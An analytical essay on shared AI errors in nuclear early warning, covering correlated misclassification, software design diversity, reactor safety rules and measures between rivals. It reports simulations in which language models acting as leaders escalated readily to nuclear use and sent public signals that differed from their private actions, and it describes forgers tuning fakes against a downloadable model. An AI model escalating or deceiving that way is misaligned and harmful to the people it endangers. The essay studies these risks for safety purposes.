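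A catalytic nuclear war is a war between two nuclear states that a third party provokes. Many strategists considered the idea unworkable during the Cold War, but Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that digital technology is making it more plausible. If both states used similar AI models, a forgery that fooled one model would probably fool the other, which would help a forger who needed to deceive both sides. If both models derived from one that anyone could download, the forger could also revise the forgery until that model classified it as genuine.

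### Both see an attack, both see nothing, or each blames the other

Suppose that debris destroys an American satellite and a Chinese one within an hour, and similar AI models in both countries wrongly classify the losses as deliberate. Each government knows that it did not attack the other's satellite, so unless there is another plausible suspect, the shared error will lead each to blame the other.

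If a third state is also a plausible attacker, both governments may wrongly conclude that it has attacked them. They might even cooperate against it. But each will probably also move forces as a precaution, and the other will have to judge whether those forces are meant for the third state or for itself.

Both sides might instead miss a real threat. If their tools misclassified a third state's launch preparations as an exercise, neither government would raise its alert, and relations between them would stay calm at first. The harm would come after the launch, when both governments would have only minutes to take in a threat they could have discussed for days.

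### How one side's alert confirms the other's fear

In the example of the destroyed satellites, the United States raises its alert because it believes that China has attacked. Chinese officials already suspect the United States, and the dispersal of American bombers gives them a second piece of evidence, this time real. They raise their own alert, and American satellites record it.

An alert should worry a rival less if it would be likely even without a planned attack. Suppose Chinese officials put the chance that the United States is preparing to strike at 10%. They assume the United States would raise its alert 90% of the time if it were preparing to strike, and 10% of the time if it were not. When they see the alert, they should raise their estimate to 50%. But if American tools have misread the satellite loss in the same way, the United States is also quite likely to raise its alert when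 it is not preparing to strike. If that likelihood is 60%, the correct estimate is only 14%.

The mistake is to treat the rival's alert as independent of the event that alarmed both sides. This mistake is hard to avoid, because a government can allow for the rival's error only if it suspects that it has made the same one. If Chinese officials knew that debris had destroyed the satellites, they could guess why the Americans were frightened and perhaps tell them about the debris. If they had made the same error as the Americans, they would have no innocent explanation for the American alert.

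The lower estimate of 14% is only the probability that the United States was preparing a strike all along. The crisis would still be dangerous, because a government that never planned to attack may do so if it becomes convinced that its rival is about to.

### When sharing errors makes war more likely

If the models' accuracy stays the same, sharing errors means that both governments are mistaken at the same time more often, which seems more dangerous than only one being mistaken. It also creates more occasions on which neither government is mistaken.

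Suppose each side misreads 1 in 100 ambiguous events that it did not cause. If the errors are independent, both sides misread the same event 1 time in 10,000. If they share half their errors, the beta-factor model gives a rate of about 1 in 200. The table shows how sharing errors changes the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side is wrong | 98.01% | 98.50% |
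| Only one side is wrong | 1.98% | 1.00% |
| Both sides are wrong | 0.01% | 0.50% |

With a shared blind spot, both sides are wrong at the same time about fifty times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, but the chance that at least one side is wrong falls from about 2% to 1.5%.

If one calm side can always defuse a crisis, war requires both sides to be mistaken, and sharing errors makes war about fifty times as likely. But if one mistaken side is enough to start a war, sharing errors makes war about a quarter less likely.

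Reality is presumably somewhere in between. Because each side's error rate is fixed, every extra event that both misread replaces two events that only one would have misread. Sharing therefore increases the risk of war only if an event that both misread is more than twice as dangerous as an event that one misreads. Suppose war follows 1% of one-sided errors and 5% of two-sided ones. If half of each side's errors become shared, the expected number of wars per 10,000 ambiguous events rises from about 2 to 3.5. If war instead follows 4% of one-sided errors and still 5% of two-sided ones, the number falls from about 8 to 6.5.

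History helps only a little in choosing between these figures. In the false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995, one side was alarmed and no war followed, which suggests that one-sided errors are usually survivable. People and sensors on the alarmed side did most of the work of correcting the error, and the rival unknowingly helped by doing nothing that looked like an attack. None of these cases shows what would have happened if the rival had also been raising its alert, though this would very likely have made the alarm much more convincing.

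A calm government can explain itself to its rival over several days but can do very little in fifteen minutes. Language models are most likely to cause errors in strategic warning, which is slow enough to give a calm rival a chance to help. An error that alarms the rival too therefore does the most harm there. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could speed up escalation and flood leaders with information. If so, a calm government might have too little time even in a slow crisis.

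The risk of war also depends on how secure each side's weapons are. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that states take fewer dangerous risks with AI when they are confident in their second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive an attack and could retaliate. The same confidence should let a mistaken government wait for more evidence. A government that feared losing its whole arsenal might not wait, and Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as countries that might feel vulnerable enough to be tempted by automation. In a crisis involving such a state, an error on one side is more likely to be enough to start a war. The crisis would be more dangerous to begin with, and it would matter less whether both sides made the same error. Horowitz acknowledges that the evidence does not yet settle how AI will affect stability.

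### Models as leaders in a simulated crisis

There seems to be no published test of whether rival models misread the same crisis event. The best-known experiment on models in nuclear crises, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), examines what they do once a crisis has begun. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and a threat to the regime's survival.

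On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Both players moved at the same time, and the one that acted more aggressively usually gained territory.

The models escalated readily. At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game, and in 76% of games at least one side went as far as threatening an all-out nuclear strike. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level and the simulation's accident rule raised it to all-out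 war.

The 95% figure that AI Frontiers quotes for the use of nuclear weapons comes from this study. Payne reports that 95% of games had tactical nuclear strikes and that 95% had nuclear signals from both sides. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the figure only for signals and threats. These statements are compatible, since 20 games out of 21 is 95%.

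Deadlines greatly changed the results. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, usually by showing restraint while its opponent advanced. It won six of the eight games with a deadline and used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight.

The games in which a model played itself most closely resemble a crisis between states with the same AI, and their outcomes varied widely. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear level on turn 4, and their game ended on turn 7. Two copies of Gemini reached it on turn 1, and their game ended on turn 9. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for the full 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Payne attributes Claude's rapid escalation partly to each copy treating the other's threats as credible and escalating in response. But each model played itself only once, each of these games used a different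 scenario, and only Gemini's had a deadline, so the scenarios could explain the different outcomes as well as the models do.

None of this tests whether both players would misread the same event. After every turn, each player saw exactly what the other had done, and neither had to interpret an outside event with a hidden cause. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne writes that he wanted to see what the models thought about their enemies, how far they trusted them and why they acted as they did.

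In the simulation, a nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of accidentally going one to three steps further than the model intended, and this happened at least once in 86% of games. Only the player responsible knew that it was an accident, so the opponent could mistake it for a deliberate move, but the two players could not both make that mistake. Similarly, Russia could not have been surprised by its own exercise at the time of the Ramstein alarm.

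One scenario comes close to the aftermath of a simultaneous misreading. Its briefing says that the opponent is preparing a massive nuclear strike and may launch within hours. When both players get this briefing, each starts out fearing an attack by the other, though the fear comes from the experimenter and not from a flaw in the models. In one game against GPT-5.2, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on turn 4. In a game against Gemini, Claude noted significant gaps in the intelligence and began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. Gemini eased off in response, but Claude later escalated anyway and won. One sceptical player calmed the crisis for a few turns, but a single game is weak evidence that one calm side is enough.

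In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) got less alarming results from a similar game about a border dispute between two nuclear states. Their AI players avoided war in the first version, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations, and avoided it again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when League and Dawson instructed that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version just a few times. Unlike Payne's players, theirs had no set goals at first and could write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and League and Dawson do not know which of these differences mattered.

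Other analysts attribute the tendency to training text that covers coercion and deterrence much more than de-escalation. If they are right, rival states' models could share the tendency. If the instructions are responsible, as League and Dawson suspect, two states with identical models could get quite different advice by setting different objectives.

### Could similar models make rivals safer?

People often wrongly assume that an opponent thinks as they do, and Payne found models making the same mistake. GPT-5.2 tended to do what it had announced, and it mistook Claude's deliberate habit of going further than it had signaled for poor self-control. GPT-5.2's assumption that its opponent thought as it did would have been roughly right if it had faced a copy of itself. If two governments used similar models, each could use its own to estimate how the other's model would interpret a planned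 exercise, and change the plan if it looked too much like an attack.

Similar models might also narrow disagreements about who would win a war. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. One state puts its chance of winning at 70%, so it expects a war to be worth 60 and will not settle for less. The other puts its own chance at 60% and will not settle for less than 50. Their demands add up to 110, so no division of the territory satisfies both. If both governments relied on similar models that put the first state's chance at 60%, the demands would fall to 50 and 30, leaving room for a deal. This would be true even if the estimate were wrong, as long as both sides believed it.

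*Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2025) reviews broader claims that AI could steady relations between nuclear states by analysing complex situations faster, detecting threats more reliably or helping leaders understand a rival's motives. Zatsepina objects that these benefits depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which rivals seldom have. The argument from similarity needs less trust, because a government can study a similar model without the rival's help. But it requires the models to stay similar after each side adds its secret files, and those files are a large part of why governments disagree about their chances.

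Predictability has drawbacks too. A government that knew which preparations its rival's tool would dismiss as an exercise could use them to prepare a surprise attack. The two Claudes also show that rivals can escalate faster because they take each other's intentions seriously. And a tool that predicts the rival's tool may not predict the rival's leader. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) relays the argument that an AI built to assume rational actors might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Two such tools could have agreed on what would happen next and both been wrong about Kennedy and Khrushchev.

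### Different doctrines in different models

Zatsepina sees more danger in the differences between rivals' AI systems than in flaws they share. She argues that nuclear states mean different things by deterrence, and that AI systems reflecting their separate doctrines are more likely to amplify the misunderstanding than to resolve it.

Zatsepina's case is Russia, whose doctrine of "strategic deterrence" extends beyond the threat of nuclear retaliation to a continuous effort to influence an adversary, in peace and war, through military and non-military means. Russia's 2014 military doctrine extended strategic deterrence to precision conventional weapons and information operations. She associates this tradition with coercive signals, deliberate ambiguity and early escalation, whereas Western approaches emphasize norms and economic pressure, such as sanctions, more.

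Russia might move missiles during a dispute to frighten NATO into backing down. A Russian tool trained on Russian doctrine might class the move as ordinary deterrence and predict that NATO will hesitate. A Western tool that associates deterrence with keeping forces in place might class it as preparation for an attack. Both tools would be working as designed, each applying the doctrine it was trained on. Zatsepina calls the result inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately and the other sees a greater threat than the first intended.

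Her argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. Payne's results give it some indirect support, because models with the same briefings but different habits badly misjudged one another. Gemini twice dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as bluffs shortly before GPT-5.2 carried out a devastating strike. But those habits came from the developers' training, not from national doctrine. Two of the three models also escalated quickly against copies of themselves, so similarity did not guarantee restraint.

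The argument from doctrine covers more of what happens in a crisis. Rivals spend most of a crisis watching each other's exercises, alerts and speeches. Each side knows the truth about its own actions, but differences in doctrine can lead the other side to misread any of them. A shared blind spot can at first mislead both sides only about events that neither caused, which are rarer. If rival models are as dissimilar as Zatsepina fears, misread signals are probably the more common danger.

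Rival states' models built on the same base model could both mistake a failed satellite for a deliberate attack, then recommend different responses because they were trained on different doctrines. One government might make a show of force intended as a warning, and the other might take it for the next stage of the attack it already believed was under way.

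## Whether using different models solves the problem

If tools built on the same model tend to be wrong together, the obvious remedy is to build them on different models. Software engineers tried this idea decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program for the same task, the programs run side by side, and the majority answer is used. The method delivers its full benefit only if the teams' programs fail on different inputs.

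### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson published the classic test of that assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simple missile defence system. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, check them against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. After every program had passed 200 random test cases, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

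Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two of the 1,255 cases, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is not true once a computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. This oversight made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 cases where the second did. Contact between classmates cannot explain the pattern, because the shared faults appeared at both universities.

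Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and three of his former students criticized the experiment, arguing that the task was too small, the testing inadequate and the process too casual, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own six-program experiment, identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had counted faults but had never tested whether failures were independent. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The critics' specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. A later NASA study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, also rejected the assumption that failures were independent.

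The critics had a point about realism, since all of these experiments used students. But Knight and Leveson had claimed only that the failures were not independent, not that diversity was useless. In their data, a majority vote among three programs failed on about 0.004% of cases, compared with 0.07% for an average single program. That is a seventeenfold improvement, though independent failures would have made it more than 600-fold. These figures are averages, and *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

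The gain also varies between tasks. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, reports that an average group of three programs failed about 13 times less often than a single program in a later flight-control experiment, but only four times less often in the NASA study. Knight and Leveson's reply gives figures for the NASA study that imply a thirtyfold gain, so the estimate depends on the method. Bishop suspects that the missile task was close to a worst case, because its logic often needed only one of several conditions to be true. An error in one condition is then hidden whenever another condition is true, so errors in different programs tend to show up on the same inputs. A warning tool that raises an alarm if any of several indicators is present would have the same structure.

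Bishop also describes a German experiment with reactor software in which testing removed most of the ordinary programming faults but few of those that came from the specification. Specification faults made up 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 left after acceptance testing. Warning tools have no specification in quite this sense, but they may share a doctrine, a list of warning signs or a standard prompt. Replacing one of the models will not correct an error in that shared material.

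### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained that programs can fail together even when the teams writing them don't influence each other, because some inputs are harder than others for every team.

Let θ be the difficulty of an input, meaning the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on it. Two teams that work separately will both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

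chance that both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the value expected if failures were independent. The second measures how much difficulty varies across inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the formula with an invented system in which 99% of inputs never cause a failure. Each of the rest causes between 10% and 70% of programs to fail. An average program fails on 0.58% of inputs, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 0.003%. In fact both fail on 0.37%, more than a hundred times as many, and nearly all of that comes from the variance. Nuclear warning probably resembles this example, since most events are easy to dismiss and a few would be hard for anyone to interpret.

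Adding more programs reduces failures less than it would if the programs failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee considered a case where an average program fails on 1 input in 5,000 and the designers want a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but under a plausible spread of difficulty across inputs, it takes seventeen. If more than half of all programs fail on some inputs, adding programs to the vote makes a wrong answer on those inputs more certain. As the group grows, the failure rate then approaches the share of such inputs instead of zero, much as the all-wrong rate for language models levels off. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a vote among seven programs fails less often than a vote among any larger number.

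The formula assumes that all the teams draw on the same range of methods. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended it to teams that have to work in different ways, so that each method has its own difficulty for each input:

chance that both fail = (average θ for method A × average θ for method B) + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs, and negative if A tends to fail where B does well. When it is negative, the two fail together less often than independence would predict. Bishop describes pairs of faults in reactor software that never caused a joint failure, because one fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0. Similarly, a tool whose only errors are false alarms and a tool whose only errors are missed attacks can never both be wrong about the same event. A second method is therefore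 most valuable when it has different weaknesses from the first, and another developer's language model may not be different enough.

### Choosing language models that differ

Cost was always a major objection to N-version programming, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with the method again. A warning centre could also run several language models side by side, but it would be difficult to know which ones differ in a useful way.

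Tieman and Markou propose a measure that requires no answer key. They asked 38 models from 20 providers the same 100 open-ended questions many times and ran pairs of answers through a file-compression program. Such programs save space by exploiting repeated patterns, so two texts with similar patterns take up less room when compressed together. Some of that similarity comes from length and the mix of characters. To remove it, the researchers scrambled the characters in each answer, compressed the answers again and subtracted the similarity they found in the scrambled versions. The remainder measures how differently two models put their text together.

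The researchers then gave the models ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs of models that had scored as more different chose the same wrong answer less often, even after allowing for accuracy and for how similar the models' answers were in meaning. The average correlation was −0.22, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. It was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly distinguishable from zero on only four, and it shrank by up to half with better measures of meaning.

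To test whether the measure was useful, they selected the 200 most diverse of the more than 500,000 possible groups of five models. Under majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of similar accuracy. They also gave more right answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. In a related analysis, the number of questions that all five models got wrong fell by only 0.39 per 100.

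This helps, but only a little for warning purposes. In the earlier example of two sources that share 39% of their false alarms, the second alarm makes the evidence of an attack about 2.3 times stronger. Cutting the shared false alarms by a tenth would raise that to about 2.6 times. A second source that shared only 1% of its false alarms with the first would make the evidence about 80 times stronger.

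The comparison is slightly unfair to Tieman and Markou, because their comparison groups already mixed models from many providers. Their figure measures only the extra benefit of choosing the models carefully, and mixing models at all may bring a larger benefit. They attribute the modest effect partly to how little today's models differ. Stricter voting did not increase it. When four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups left more questions unanswered and were no more accurate on the ones they answered. The method's main attraction is that a government could apply it to secret tools without knowing the right answers. It could check, for instance, whether buying from different suppliers had made the errors of the Pentagon's tools any more varied.

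A government could also commission a model trained on different data. Cohen and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a trained model may get a case wrong. The error may depend on random choices during training, in which case retraining on the same data may correct it. Or the data may be unrepresentative, in which case only additional independent data helps. In the worst case they construct, reducing the joint failure rate on a particular case from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 takes about three times as much data, and no such data exists for wars that have never happened.

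### Checks of a different kind

Some remedies try to find a source with different weaknesses, and others make a shared weakness easier to notice.

A check that uses no language model is the most promising of the first kind. A rule-based program that computes a missile's path from radar measurements doesn't use diplomatic cables, so a forged one cannot affect its result. Its errors come from other sources, such as satellites and falling rocket bodies. But it can only assess objects in flight. For judging a rival's intentions, the nearest equivalent is an analyst who reads the original reports and writes down a conclusion before seeing any AI tool's output.

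That skill may fade if nobody practises it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (2026) that a commander's intuition develops through practice, and that algorithmic monoculture removes the variety of thinking that lets people recognise what shared models cannot. Their argument draws on military theory rather than experiments, but it suggests that some staff should regularly work without the tools.

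Staff at the command posts recognised the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 because they could check the raw sensor data. To preserve that safeguard, designers would have to keep a separate path from the sensors to a display, and commanders would have to keep people trained to read it. This would expose errors made when software merges or interprets the data, but not errors in the sensors themselves.

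Labelling each report with the name and version of every model that contributed to it would let an official count three reports from one model as one judgement. In the earlier example of the fabricated report, the official would then estimate a 25% chance that warheads had moved, instead of 75%. Anyone summarising the report would have to keep the label, and the label would not show that one model had learned from another's outputs. Still, labels are inexpensive, and they correct the mistake that makes shared errors dangerous, which is giving agreement too much weight. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that the Pentagon set standards for reliability and monitorability when it buys decision-support software, and those standards could include a labelling rule.

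Staggered updates address the narrower problem of bad updates. If a centre updates one tool at a time and compares it with the others for a few weeks, a bad update reaches only one of them. However, some tools go longer without the latest security fixes.

Giving identical copies slightly different inputs can also help. Littlewood and colleagues cite fault-tolerant computers made by Tandem, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The second copy survived 82% of the software failures that stopped the first, because many faults appear only when the machine is in one exact state. The equivalent for a language model is to ask the same question in different words, which should catch answers that depend on phrasing. Rewording will not supply knowledge the model lacks. In a related experiment with the 27 missile programs, some faults recurred 99% of the time after a slight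 change to the input.

### The rules for reactors

Nuclear regulators have had to decide how much protection against shared failures is enough. Designers commonly give a reactor several protection channels. According to *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, by Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, each channel reads plant data separately and can trigger a safe shutdown by itself, and the channels differ so that a design fault in one is less likely to be in all of them.

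The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out its policy on digital systems in 1993 and has revised it since. The original policy required applicants to assume that a common-mode failure had occurred in the safety software, and then to work through each accident in the plant's safety analysis. Wherever the failure would disable a safety function, the applicant had to provide a different means of protection that the same failure was unlikely to affect. Operators also had to have displays and manual controls independent of the safety computers.

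A warning centre could prepare for a shared failure without knowing how often its tools fail together. Its staff would suppose that every tool based on a given model had made the same mistake about the same event, then identify what would expose the mistake and how soon. If nothing would expose it in the time available, the centre would need another source. This approach does not require the centre to assume that separate programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli of NASA showed in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can justify that assumption for extremely reliable systems.

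Even a modest reliability target takes a lot of testing. By Littlewood and colleagues' figures, 4,600 simulated emergencies without a failure are enough for 99% confidence that a protection system fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies. Engineers understand reactor physics well enough to simulate thousands of realistic faults, but nobody can simulate that many nuclear crises with the same confidence.

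The larger difference is that a reactor has a safe state and a nuclear warning system does not. If one channel wrongly shuts down a reactor, the owner loses money. Railway signals in the Gothenburg area of Sweden also had a safe state, and turned red when the two signalling programs disagreed. But a country that ignores a real nuclear attack could lose its forces, and one that acts on a false warning could start a war. The closest equivalent to a safe state is a step that protects forces without threatening anyone, but a rival may still see it as a threat.

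### What diversity costs

One model is usually the best for a given task, so a tool that uses a different model will often be weaker. Suppose a strong tool gives a false alarm on 2% of harmless events. The table compares three partners for it. The two partners that use different models each repeat 40% of the strong tool's false alarms.

| Second tool | Both give a false alarm | At least one gives a false alarm |
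|---|---|---|
| A copy of the first | 2% | 2% |
| A different tool, equally good | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| A different tool with a 5% false-alarm rate | 0.8% | 6.2% |

If the centre acts only when both tools agree, even the weaker second tool cuts false alarms by more than half. This rule also causes more missed attacks, because the weaker tool can block a correct warning. If either tool can raise the alarm alone, using different tools increases false alarms, and a weak second tool triples them. Staff who had to investigate three times as many might start to ignore them.

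Keeping development teams apart can also introduce errors. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against writing separate versions of the flight software for its 777 because the teams would have had to limit their contact with the system engineers, and that contact was an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Contractors who were not allowed to see each other's warning tools might likewise fail to learn that one of them had misunderstood what the officers needed.

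Each additional model is also another system to secure, with a developer to vet, weights to protect and updates to test. Whether a second model makes an attack easier or harder depends on the rule for raising an alarm. If either model can raise one alone, an adversary can cause a false alarm by targeting the less secure model. If both must agree, the adversary has to deceive both to cause a false alarm, but can suppress a real warning by corrupting either.

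In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) sees a strong security case for diversity. He worries that if AI systems replace the people who pass on and carry out orders, one hack or one misaligned system could subvert much of the force. He proposes borrowing three safeguards from nuclear command. Integrity of command ensures that forces act only on genuine orders. Soundness of command requires a check on the orders themselves, such as approval by more than one person. Containment limits how much of the force any one compromised part can reach, and avoids "a single shared vulnerability".

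Containment is the safeguard most relevant to shared models, although Torges discusses control of forces, not warning. If different commands used different models, a hidden flaw in one model would affect only the commands using it. He expects governments to accept containment fairly readily because it protects the commander's control, whereas commanders often resist soundness of command because it constrains them. Containment is harder in a warning system because a single mistaken report can influence a decision about the whole arsenal, while a compromised drone unit can do only as much damage as its own weapons allow. Containment in warning therefore also requires limits on how far one model's assessment can spread before someone checks it against another source.

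### Measures between rivals

None of these remedies controls what a rival installs. A government can start with its own systems by holding a fail-safe review, a systematic search for ways its nuclear forces, warning systems and command systems could lead to accidental, unauthorised or mistaken use of nuclear weapons. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress called for another in 2021. Rivals could each hold one without revealing any secrets to the other.

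A review that looked only at nuclear systems would miss most of the AI that could matter. Shanahan wants leaders to demand a review that also covers conventional platforms, sensors, intelligence systems and information networks. NTI (2025), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear threats, interviewed experts for a study of AI and nuclear security. They warned that keeping a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient" if technology undermines the information that person relies on.

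The same concern applies to the main agreement between the United States and China. On 16 November 2024, the two countries' leaders met in Lima and jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Saltini and Pan, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, 2024). The statement does not cover the tools that inform that decision, so both leaders could respect it fully while acting on the same mistaken assessment.

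Sharing data on false alarms would deal with the problem more directly. If each side told the other which harmless events had triggered its warning systems, both could look for common patterns and test their tools on those events. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a centre in Moscow where their officers would exchange warning data, but it never opened. An exchange about AI errors would be even harder, because a list of false alarms gives the other side clues about what the sensors and models can detect.

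Inspecting the models themselves is further off. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes proposals for states to agree on which weights, code, training data and logs to open to inspection, with protections so that no state has to hand over everything. Even with full access to a rival's weights, inspectors would have to test the model on suitable cases to find out which events it would misread.

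A hotline helps in a different way, because it can bring in information that neither side's models have. If debris had destroyed an American satellite and a Chinese one, each side could learn of the other's loss in a call, which would give both a reason to consider an innocent cause. But a call does little good if each side is already convinced that the other is lying, and the other side may not take the call. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China had declined a call with the US defence secretary.

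### Why a state might keep a shared blind spot secret

Suppose American testers find that their own tool and the leading Chinese models all misread a certain kind of event. Whether the United States would gain by telling China depends on the direction of the error.

If the models mistake harmless events for attacks, both countries have a strong interest in correcting them, since a Chinese false alarm could kill Americans. If the models mistake attack preparations for exercises, the United States has much less reason to tell China about the flaw. Telling China before American tools were repaired would show it how to hide an attack from them. After the repair, only Chinese tools would have the flaw, which American planners might regard as an advantage. The United States would therefore be tempted to repair its own tools without telling China.

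Even a well-meant disclosure might fail, because a country planning a surprise attack would also advise China to distrust its warnings about a certain kind of missile movement. Chinese officials would want proof, and the proof might expose how the Americans test their systems or what they know about Chinese ones. Admitting the flaw could also embarrass the government and reduce its allies' confidence in its warning system.

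If one side quietly fixes a shared flaw that causes false alarms, the effect is also uncertain, because the rival would still make the error. The side that fixed the flaw would stay calm and could try to reassure the rival, but an alarmed rival would still be dangerous.

Researchers outside government could avoid part of this difficulty. If they found that public American and Chinese models misread the same invented exercise, they could publish the case, and each government could test its secret tools on it without admitting anything or having to trust the other's account. But a forger who wanted to set the two countries against each other could read the same publication, so if the flaw is easy to exploit, researchers might do better to tell both governments privately and give them time to fix it.
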